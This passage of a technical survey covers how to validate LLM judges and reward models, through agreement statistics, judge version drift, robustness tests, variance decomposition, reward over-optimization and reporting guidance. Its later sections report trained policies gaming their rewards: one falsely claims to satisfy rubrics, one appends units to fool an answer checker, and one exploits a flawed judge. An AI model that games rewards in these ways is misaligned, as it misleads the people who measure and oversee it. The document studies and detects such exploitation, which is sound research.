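| Framing of the request | GPT-5.5 matches human majority | Kappa | All three people agree |
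|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 87.5% | 0.62 | 79.5% |
| Overt | 93.0% | 0.86 | 92.5% |
| Covert | 77.7% | 0.55 | 77.2% |
| Most covert | 96.5% | 0.91 | 94.0% |
| Benign | 99.0% | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Covertness alone doesn't explain this pattern, since among the improper requests, agreement was highest for the most covert ones. A more likely explanation is the kind of help requested. Many requests in the most overt group and the covert group seek advice, such as whether one may fill in missing results. Those in the overt group and the most covert group ask for a finished product, such as a table with those results in it. A reply to a request for advice can contain both a warning and some help, which makes it harder for people and judges to classify.

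The study's headline kappa of 0.857 overstates agreement on the improper requests. Raw agreement over all five framings was 90.8%, so this kappa implies that chance agreement was only about 36%, which is too low for two labels. The calculation evidently counted the verdicts on benign requests ("helpful compliance" and "false refusal") as two further labels. The judge could not confuse these with the other two, because its prompt specified which pair to use. For the four improper framings alone, raw agreement was 88.7%, and kappa can be at most about 0.78.

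The results for each framing are more useful. The main finding of *SciIntBench* is that models failed to refuse 71.7% of the most covert requests, the framing on which the judge agreed best with people. The refusal rate of 45.4% for covert requests is much less certain, because the judge and the human majority disagreed on 22% of those responses.

Agreement can also depend on who wrote the text. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) had LLM judges decide whether disaster reports contained each of 15 types of information, such as casualty figures and funding. Kumar then labeled 50 items from professional reports and 50 from machine-written ones without seeing the judges' verdicts.

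| Judge | Kappa on professional reports | Kappa on machine-written reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.86 | 0.73 |

With 50 items per group, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 to 0.25, so Gemini's drop could easily be noise, and Luna's is borderline. One person made all the labels, and they cover only one disaster, Cyclone Idai, although both judges scored reports on four other disasters.

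Even a possible drop matters because the study compares machine-written reports with professional ones. For Cyclone Idai, Gemini scored the best group of machine-written reports about the same as the professional reports on completeness (0.827 and 0.821), while Luna scored the machine-written group slightly lower (0.819 and 0.845). If Luna makes more errors on machine-written text, those errors may explain some of that gap. Kumar therefore considers the Gemini results better supported.

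### New prompts and judge versions

Some changes affect how strict a judge is much more than how it ranks items. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and the most lenient judge differed by 219 points on average, which the correlations alone would not have shown.

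When the rubric was reworded, the order of the judges from harshest to most lenient stayed nearly the same on the Portuguese essays, with a rank correlation of 0.89. On a set of English essays, the correlation was only 0.56. A team that has found its judge insensitive to rewording in one language should therefore check again in another.

A judge's prompt can also include text that the evaluation team did not write. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had models review submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and ran the Claude models through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.6 leaned toward accepting 82% of the papers, rating them 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. When Guo replaced the tool's system prompt with a single line, that share fell to 57%. The same change did not alter any of Opus 5.5's ratings.

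Switching to a new version of the judge had a larger effect than any of Guo's prompt changes. The table shows ratings of the same 22 to 24 papers with the same prompt.

| Reviewer | Share of ratings leaning toward acceptance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

On 183 randomly drawn submissions, the drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 was 52 points. Telling both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not help, as Opus 4.6 then favored 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 still favored 12%.

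The ranking of papers changed less. The two versions' rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for repeated runs of a single version. A conference could therefore carry over much of the ranking, but not a rule such as "accept papers rated 3 or higher".

The stricter version is not necessarily worse. Its critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, and a third model found support in the paper for 83% of them. Opus 4.6's critiques listed a median of 12, and the third model found support for 87%. Finding the right cutoff requires human decisions, which are also noisy. Across 36,464 submissions, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of two others.

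Newer judges can be more lenient than the ones they replace. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three upgrades of open models on research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and Mistral-Small 3.2 was more lenient on average than its predecessor. The bigger problem was that the Mistral upgrade replaced 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%. Because 93% of the scores had the same value, most selected proposals were tied with rejected ones.

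A newer or larger judge does not reliably make fewer errors. Yang and colleagues compared each judge with the next one in its series on three datasets of answer pairs. Only two of the 18 differences in accuracy were significant after correcting for the number of tests, and both came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 judge with the next larger one. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases was significant.

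A team can detect a change in strictness with a fixed set of items, called anchors, that both versions grade. If the versions' scores on the same item differ by d on average, and these differences have a standard deviation of s, the number of anchors needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change is about

n = 7.84 × s² / d²

If the standard deviation is 80 points, 20 essays are enough to detect a shift of 50 points in the average score, and 100 essays are enough to detect a shift of about 22. In Sunkavalli's study, all five version changes altered the average score, by up to 133 points. A set of 20 anchor essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100.

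Anchors with human scores can also correct the shift. Without a correction, a school's scores could have fallen by 133 points when it changed judges between two years, even if its students wrote equally well in both. After Sunkavalli adjusted each version's scores to the human scores, the apparent decline shrank to 0.1 points. The judges still disagreed about individual essays after the adjustment.

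### Whether the judge responds to the right property

A judge can agree with the labels on a validation set for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. In a study of whether judges react to overstated scientific claims, Chen and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in datasets used to validate evaluators. In RewardBench, the shorter answer is the correct one in 59.7% of pairs. An evaluator that always chose the shorter answer would be right that often on RewardBench, but only 40.3% of the time on a dataset where the longer answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs.

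RM-Bench is harder to exploit through surface features, such as length and formatting, because it includes each answer in several styles. A predictor that used only surface features was right on 54.7% of RM-Bench pairs, compared with 67.4% of MT-bench pairs. High agreement is stronger evidence of validity on a dataset where such a predictor does badly.

In the study's editing test, which the first section described, how many changes of meaning the seven judges missed depended on the type of edit:

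| Edit to the claim | Share of edits that changed the judges' verdict |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" instead of "some" | 45% |
| Extension to another domain | 45% |
| Removal of stated conditions | 38% |
| Added intensifier, such as "substantially" | 24% |
| Removal of a hedge, such as "may" | 21% |
| Formatting only (should not change the verdict) | 3% |

The seven judges' overall reaction rates ranged from 9% for Llama 4 Scout to 56% for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven reacted more often to claims that covered too many cases (38% on average) than to claims that were too certain (26%). A validation set with mostly one type of overstatement would therefore give a poor estimate of how many overstatements a judge catches when the types are mixed differently.

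People have to confirm what each edit does. The first version of the study's supposedly harmless padding added phrases such as "as is well known", and most annotators thought about two-thirds of these edits made the claim stronger. Without this check, a judge that reacted correctly to the edits would have looked unstable.

### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

The research organization RAND released a free tool in March 2026 that automates tests of this kind. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe how it takes a benchmark's responses, has a language model alter them, and compares the judge's score for each altered response with the score it should receive. The main alterations are:

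- Rewriting a response so that it deserves the opposite verdict.
- Changing only the layout, with extra blank lines, spaces or indentation.
- Paraphrasing the response, or making it longer or shorter without changing its content.
- Writing new responses that deserve each score on a scale.
- Editing the record of an AI agent's actions so that it breaks or meets a rule.

The harness also submits unchanged copies of a response to check whether the judge repeats its score. A second model can verify the alterations, and people can accept, edit or reject them.

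The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. The table shows how often their scores matched the expected ones, averaged over the four judges. FORTRESS and HarmBench require yes-or-no verdicts about harmful responses, while PERSUADE requires grades from 1 to 6 for school essays.

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copies | 83% | 68% | 38% |
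| Layout changes (average of three) | 78% | 56% | 43% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Opposite verdict | 50% | 63% | not tested |

No judge was reliable on every benchmark. Dev and colleagues also conclude that layout changes reduce judges' accuracy more than changes of wording do, but the evidence is mixed. On HarmBench, the judges matched fewer expected scores after layout changes than on unchanged copies, which fits that conclusion. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing reduced accuracy more. On PERSUADE, the judges did no worse after layout changes than on unchanged copies, so their low accuracy there reflects general difficulty with six-point grading.

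Each test used only about ten responses, which is too few to compare judges. If a judge passes five of ten, the 95% interval runs from 24% to 76%. Tests on the records of AI agents used 16 samples each. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 for these records, recognized 11 of the 16 added violations and the other judges recognized 14, a difference of only three records.

Some failures may also be due to the altered responses. A match rate of 50% on responses that should receive the opposite verdict could mean the judges were guessing, or the language model failed to write responses that deserved that verdict. The researchers reviewed the alterations for the three benchmarks in the table and saw no need to edit them. But they had to edit 14 of the 16 agents' records that were supposed to contain violations, mainly because the model's safety training limited what it would write. The harness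 is useful for finding possible weaknesses with little effort, but a team should have people check a larger sample before it publishes a failure rate.

### Accuracy on a benchmark and on similar items

Even when nothing else changes, a validation set contains only some of the items a judge could face. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included. A single accuracy figure can refer to either.

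The report concerns models that answer questions, but the distinction also applies to a judge on validation items. The judge's performance on a fixed set of items and its performance on the population they were sampled from usually have about the same estimate but different uncertainty. For the fixed set, uncertainty comes only from the judge giving different verdicts on the same item, while for the population it also comes from which items were sampled.

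Suppose a team runs a judge on 200 items. The judge is always right on 140 of them, always wrong on 20, and right half the time on the other 40, so its expected accuracy is 80%. The variance of a single verdict, 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, has two parts:

- Within items: the average of p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a right verdict on an item. This is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05.
- Between items: the variance of p across items, which is the remaining 0.11.

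With n items and k runs on each, the variances of the estimated accuracy are

benchmark accuracy: within / (n × k)

generalized accuracy: between / n + within / (n × k)

| Runs per item | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 3.1 points | ± 5.5 points |
| 10 | ± 1.0 points | ± 4.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ± 4.6 points |

More runs can remove all the uncertainty about accuracy on these 200 items, but reducing the uncertainty about accuracy on similar items mostly requires more items. The ordinary formula for a proportion gives the 5.5-point margin in the first row, which suits generalized accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy.

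Keller and colleagues recommend estimating the two parts with a generalized linear mixed model. A simple version is

log-odds of a right answer = ability of the model + easiness of the question

Each model's ability is a fixed number, while the questions' easiness values are treated as random draws from a normal distribution, whose fitted spread describes how much the questions vary. In tests of 22 models on three benchmarks, this approach gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it requires extra assumptions, such as the shape of that distribution.

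The division can also guide the design of a study. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies. Results on the table questions varied more between questions, but less between repeated attempts at the same question, than results on the fallacy questions. Adding questions would therefore help more with the tables, and adding attempts would help more with the fallacies.

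Statisticians can divide the variance further, for example by judge or by prompt wording, if the data include several of each. Zhu explains that data from one judge with one prompt cannot show how much of the variance comes from the judge. Adding items does not solve this. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) considers judges that each favor some systems over others. If these biases have a standard deviation of 2 points, a study with a single judge cannot reliably detect differences between systems smaller than 1.96 × √(2 × 2²), or 5.5 points, however many items it uses. With four judges, the limit falls to 2.8 points.

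Generalized accuracy covers only items like those in the validation set. An interval calculated from 200 English questions about common illnesses does not include the uncertainty about Japanese questions or rare diseases, and no statistical model can add that uncertainty without data on those questions or diseases.

### Setting the limits of a claim

A report should name the population its items represent, such as "English replies from our two chatbots to adults' health questions, sampled at random in October 2026". Readers can then judge how closely their own use resembles it. "Medical questions" would be too vague, because it leaves open who asked them, in what language, and which models replied.

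Results by subgroup let readers estimate agreement for their own mix of data. Someone whose data are split evenly between requests like the most overt and covert ones in *SciIntBench* could average 87.5% and 77.7% and expect about 83% agreement, rather than the overall 90.8%. Subgroups are useful when their error rates are likely to differ, as they may across languages, request types and the models that wrote the answers. Each subgroup also needs enough labels, because with 50 items and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

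A team should also decide in advance which events will trigger a new check:

| Event | Check |
|---|---|
| New judge version, provider or software around the judge | Run the judge on the old labeled items and reset any cutoff |
| New wording of the rubric or prompt | The same, with new human labels if the criteria have changed |
| New model to evaluate | Label a random sample of its responses |
| New language, topic or type of request | Label a sample and report it as a separate subgroup |
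| Unexpected change in the share of responses the judge flags | Run the anchors, and label recent responses if the anchors' scores have not changed |

The last trigger is easy to monitor because it needs no labels. If a judge normally flags 6% of 1,000 responses a week, chance alone will usually keep the weekly figure between 4.5% and 7.5%, so 9% would warrant a check. If the anchors' scores have changed too, the judge has changed; otherwise, the responses probably have.

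A steady share of flags is limited evidence that nothing has changed, because a rise in violations can cancel out a fall in the judge's sensitivity. A team should therefore also label a small random sample at fixed intervals. Using a fixed judge version reduces the number of checks needed, but providers can end access to it. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study and had no scores from it for the English essays.

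Finally, a report should list the conditions that its authors have not tested. For the health judge above, the list might include:

- languages other than English
- replies longer than any in the validation set
- questions from children, or from users who disguise what they want
- models released after October 2026
- models trained to score well with this judge

A report should have separate lists for the conditions in which the judge did badly and those in which it wasn't tested. A user can deal with a known weakness, for example by sending those cases to a person, but has to collect labels before relying on the judge in an untested condition.

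## Reward models used as training targets

Training a policy to score well with a reward model produces outputs unlike those in the reward model's validation study. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers measures how well the reward model ranks typical answers, but selection and training favor the answers with the highest scores. Some of those answers score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model has made a mistake. If optimization goes far enough, the quality the score is meant to measure stops improving or even falls. This is called over-optimization, and a validation study on ordinary answers does little to predict it.

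### How selection finds a reward model's errors

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, each with a standard deviation of 1. This reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If it picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, the winner's score is about 2.5 points above average, but its quality is only about 1.25 points above average. The rest of the apparent gain is error. With 1,000 answers, the winner's score is about 4.6 points above average and its quality is about 2.3 points above average. The gap between score and quality nearly doubles, although the model still ranks 75% of random pairs correctly.

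Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for errors that are normally distributed and unrelated to quality:

gain in quality = gain in score × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

Under this rule, more selection always improves quality, though by less than the scores increase. Quality can fall only if the errors are of another kind, such as very large errors on rare answers.

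Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but contains a trick that earns it the top score. A validation set of 500 pairs will contain about one such answer, which hardly affects the measured accuracy. Best-of-16 selection will pick a trick answer on 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 selection on 63%. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because each high score for a trick answer makes the trick more likely.

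### The best-of-n distance

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimization has moved a policy. They divide each answer's probability after optimization by its probability before, take the logarithm, and average the result over the optimized policy's answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero.

For best-of-n selection, a simple formula gives the divergence:

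KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the policy's possible answers that score below a given answer. For one random answer, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n answers, each value of u is n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it is for one random answer. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) × log u. The average of log u over the selected answers is −1/n, so the average of the logarithm is log n − (n − 1)/n.

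With 16 answers, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. If a policy often repeats the same answer, selection changes the distribution of answers less, and the true divergence is smaller. The divergence is zero for any n if the policy always gives the same answer.

### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring over-optimization with human raters would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the role of the humans. Its "gold" scores counted as the true quality. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, and optimized policies against the smaller models. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the change in the gold score:

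best-of-n selection: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimization pulls it down. Both depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The table shows the curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Change in quality |
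|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.80 | +0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 1.35 | +0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 nats | 2.00 | +1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 2.43 | +0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 3.16 | +0.66 |

A team that tested this reward model only with 16 answers would see a clear improvement and no sign of the later decline. The reward model's own score would rise throughout.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out pairs withstand optimization equally well, so results on a fixed set have some value.

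Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. A divergence of 10 nats therefore means something different for each method, so a report has to name the method along with the number. Developers often add a penalty on divergence to the reward to try to prevent over-optimization. In these experiments, the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping earlier. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

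These experiments used GPT-3 models and noise-free labels, and the gold reward model approximated human judgment imperfectly. The general shape of the curves is more likely to carry over to current systems than any particular peak.

### Later versions of the curves

The curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge. The curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. A correction for answer length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

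A revision from September 2026 adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain in quality is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. At first the divergence limits the gain, which reproduces the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues observed. Beyond a certain point, the data are the limit, and moving the policy further brings no benefit and risks over-optimization.

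More data raise this limit slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons increases the square root of log M by only 12% and justifies about 2.3 nats more divergence. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. The theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent random draw, which is a strong simplification. The formula also describes what careful optimization can achieve, so its curve levels off where those of Gao and colleagues decline.

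### RewardBench 2 in selection and in training

Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicted a reward model's success in selection better than its success in training. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, math and safety. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

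| | Best-of-16 selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 113 | 17 |
| Policy | Tulu 3 8B SFT | The same, as the starting point |
| Measure of success | Average over seven benchmarks | Average over nine benchmarks |
| Relation to the RewardBench 2 score | Correlation of 0.87 | Nearly flat among decent reward models, with sharp drops for mismatched ones |

If the 113 reward models were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.82 to 0.91. The real interval is wider, because many of the models share a base model or training data. The correlation is also higher because the models vary widely in quality, so it is a weaker guide to whether a team should prefer a model that scores 75 to one that scores 73.

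In the reinforcement learning experiments, the policy started with an average score of 54.1. Very weak reward models led to worse results, but reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored about the same, close to the 60.3 of a policy trained directly on the same preference data.

The sharp drops occurred when the reward model and the policy came from different models. The policy came from Tulu 3, while several of the best-scoring reward models came from Llama 3.1 Instruct. Both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and use the same tokenizer, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the drops. Performance also fell when the reward model was trained only on prompts unlike those used to train the policy. Weakening the divergence penalty did not close the gap, and the gap could not be predicted from other reward model benchmarks either. Malik and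 colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Seventeen training runs cannot cover every kind of mismatch. The result reported for each policy also comes from its best intermediate version over a range of settings. This shows what a reward model can achieve if training is stopped at the right moment, but it leaves out any later decline. The flat results therefore do not establish that decent reward models are equally resistant to over-optimization.

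### The spread of scores

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy gives a good answer and a bad answer equally often. The push toward the good answer is proportional to

0.5 × 0.5 × (score of the good answer − score of the bad answer)

If one reward model scores a pair of responses 0.9 and 0.1, the training push toward the better response is 0.2. If another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the push is 0.005, or 40 times weaker. Both reward models rank the pair correctly, so a benchmark would give them the same accuracy on it.

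Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* As Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, the analysis showed that if a reward model's scores for a policy's answers have little variance, the training objective is nearly flat and the policy improves slowly. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. The same reward model may clearly separate a weak policy's varied answers but give almost the same score to every answer from a stronger policy.

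Some training methods divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which enlarges small differences between them. But this also enlarges the noise in those differences by the same factor, and it doesn't help if all the scores are identical.

### Reward errors that help training

Shang and colleagues also show that some errors in a reward model do no harm, and that others speed up training. In a simplified model of training, the push on each answer is

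push = probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a bad one the rest of the time. The true quality of these answers is 1, 0.8 and −1 respectively. The table shows how training pushes the probability of each answer when the scores are correct, and when a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1.

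| Answer | Probability | Push with correct scores | Push with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | +0.014 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 30% | +0.372 | −0.006 |
| Bad | 69% | −0.386 | −0.014 |

With correct scores, the policy moves toward the mediocre answer about 26 times faster than toward the excellent one. Once it gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, its average score is close to 0.8, the excellent answer has become even rarer, and training almost stops. With the error, only the excellent answer becomes more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by the mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

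Two kinds of error are usually harmless. One is a wrong score that is still below the policy's average, since training moves away from the answer anyway. The other is a wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never gives. The proof for this second kind covers only a fixed length of training, and the answer has to be rarer the longer training runs, which matters for over-optimization.

Giving a bad answer a middling score can be harmful even if it never becomes the policy's most likely answer, because training can stall on it for a while. Partial credit can have this effect. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B had to meet two formatting constraints in each response. When one was much easier than the other and each earned half a point, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one. When only responses that met both earned a point, it could learn both. In other cases, partial credit worked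 and requiring both failed.

The researchers used these ideas to define a "harm-aware" accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever a rejected answer scores higher than the preferred one. The harm-aware version doesn't count this error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. For example, if the preferred answer scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.4 and the policy's average is 0.6, training will make both answers less likely.

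In a test of harm-aware accuracy, four small language models were trained with 13 reward models each, and a separate reward model measured the true improvement. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant for any one language model. The main results measured accuracy on the language models' training prompts, and the trends on RewardBench 2 were similar. Measuring accuracy on training prompts instead of a benchmark therefore does not by itself make it a good predictor.

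This differs greatly from the correlation of 0.87 for best-of-16 selection. Selection uses a reward model once, on answers from an unchanged policy. In reinforcement learning, each update changes the answers that the reward model scores next, so the result also depends on the policy's starting point and on the spread of the scores.

### A more accurate judge that trained a worse policy

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a case in which a more accurate judge was less useful for training. Their judges decided whether answers to science questions met each criterion of a rubric. Most of the judges were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, but one wrote out its verdicts. Each judge then supplied the reward for training the same policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, whose rubric score was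 0.232 before training.

| Judge | Macro-F1 on a fixed set | Rubric score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The most accurate judge trained the worst of the five policies. The judge with by far the lowest accuracy trained the second best.

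Xie and colleagues suggest saturation as a possible explanation. The larger probes more often gave scores near the end of the scale, so the scores for answers to the same prompt varied less. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each answer's score with the average for its prompt. If all eight answers to a prompt get full marks, none is above average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

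Other explanations are possible. The researchers refitted the 1.7B probe on fewer labels before using it for training, so the probe that scored 0.835 differed slightly from the one that supplied the reward. The comparison also appears to use a single training run per judge, and chance differences between runs could explain some of the gaps. GPT-4o supplied both the labels for the fixed set and the final rubric scores, so any bias it has could affect both columns.

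Saturation can also develop during training. *OPD Before RL* (2026), another study of rubric-based training, describes a policy whose responses increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the prompt asked for. The judge often rewarded these claims. A validation study on the untrained policy's responses would have contained few of them. After 600 training steps, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. To measure the effect of the claims, the researchers regraded the responses with a prompt that told the judge to ignore bare claims and to quote supporting text for each criterion it marked as met.

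### A scorer that failed only at full scale

A small trial run can miss a weakness that full training exposes. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on physics problems. In one side experiment, when every attempt at a problem failed, an attempt could still earn a reward if a language model judged that it had set up the physics correctly.

In a trial with eight problems per step, nothing changed noticeably. At the full scale of 96 problems per step, the policy learned to append the units that the answer-matching program required, which produced an apparent gain of 99% but no real improvement. The loophole seems to have been in that program and not in the judge that the experiment was meant to test, so a validation study of the judge alone would not have found it. The evidence is thin, since there was only one full-scale run and its absolute scores are lost, but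 it is a clear example of a scorer that looked harmless under light optimization and failed under heavier optimization.

In a related experiment, the policy had to write out the setup as a separate section. A lenient judge marked 75% of the required claims as established, but a strict grader accepted only 34%. When a stricter judge provided the reward, the share of correct content in these sections rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Yet after 30 updates, the policy's accuracy on new problems was 0.202, slightly below the 0.238 of a policy trained without this reward. The stricter judge measured the setup reasonably well, but a better written setup did not lead to more correct answers.

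Whether a loophole gets exploited during training also depends on the policy. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used the same deliberately flawed judge in two runs. The judge accepted any answer that was not in the required box. In the run where the policy already produced some answers of this kind, exploitation began at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 of them. In the run where the policy did not already produce them, only 5 of 76,800 samples had that form, and the policy never learned to exploit the flaw.

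### What a claim about training must add

A claim that a reward model is reliable enough for training should specify the policy, including its base model and starting version. The RewardBench 2 experiments show how much changing the policy can matter, even when the tokenizer and original base model stay the same. A result for one policy has to be checked again for another, just as it would for a new topic or judge version.

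The claim must also state the method and amount of optimization. For best-of-n selection, the number of answers is enough. For reinforcement learning, readers need the number of steps, prompts per step and answers per prompt, as well as the final KL divergence and any penalty on it. If the developers stopped early or picked the best of several versions of the policy, they should explain how they chose the stopping point or version, since the next team may not be able to stop at the same point.

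People should label fresh outputs from late in training, because optimization has shaped them. Suppose a judge serves as the reward, and raters check 200 accepted outputs from the start of training and 200 from the end. If 5 of the early ones and 20 of the late ones are wrong, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong has risen from 2.5% (95% interval 1.1% to 5.7%) to 10% (6.6% to 14.9%). If the policy had simply improved, this share would have fallen, because the judge would have had fewer wrong answers to accept. The judge must therefore be accepting a larger share of the wrong answers than before. Over-sampling the highest-scoring outputs is worthwhile because exploits are most likely there, but the results then need to be weighted to correct for the over-sampling. For a reward model, the same labels can show whether its margins are still calibrated.

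*Which Loopholes Get Found?* describes a way to track such a change through a whole run. Every ten steps, the policy answers 100 test problems twice, and the researchers measure the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted by the judge, separately for each type of loophole. They subtract the share at step zero so that errors the judge already made before training do not count as exploitation. The method requires problems with known answers.

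Without known answers, a team can use a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the policy's responses every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. Suppose the training judge's average score rises from 0.50 to 0.85 while the stronger judge's rises from 0.45 to 0.60. The gap has grown from 0.05 to 0.25, which suggests that much of the apparent progress is exploitation. A constant difference in how high the two judges score would not widen the gap, but that difference can change as the responses change. If both judges miss the same flaws, their scores can rise together without any improvement in quality.

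The final result therefore needs a measure of quality that was not used in the reward or to decide when to stop training. Members of Xie and colleagues' team compared answers from the policy trained with the 1.7B probe and from the untrained policy, without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained policy's answer in 72 of 100 cases. The trained policy also answered 38.8% of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions correctly, compared with 33.5% before training. These checks are small, but they are much stronger evidence that training improved the policy than another score from GPT-4o would be. They do not establish that the 1.7B probe is a better training target than the larger probes. That would require the same checks on the policies trained with the larger probes.

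## What reporting standards require

Since early 2026, governments have published several guides to running and reporting AI evaluations, some of which cover automated graders. The guides agree on many points, including the need for confidence intervals. But an evaluator could follow two of them closely without publishing how often the grader is wrong.

### Four guides and their legal force

In January 2026, NIST released a draft called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that adoption is voluntary and that the main audience is technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI. The public comment period closed on March 31, and international guidance from July 2026 still cites the draft.

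One of the three sections of the NIST AI 800-2 draft covers analysis and reporting. It says evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors and should not draw conclusions beyond what the benchmark covers, according to the summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University researchers, 2026) quotes another recommendation, to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". If the item-level results include each output and the judge's verdict on it, other researchers can label a sample and measure the judge's errors themselves.

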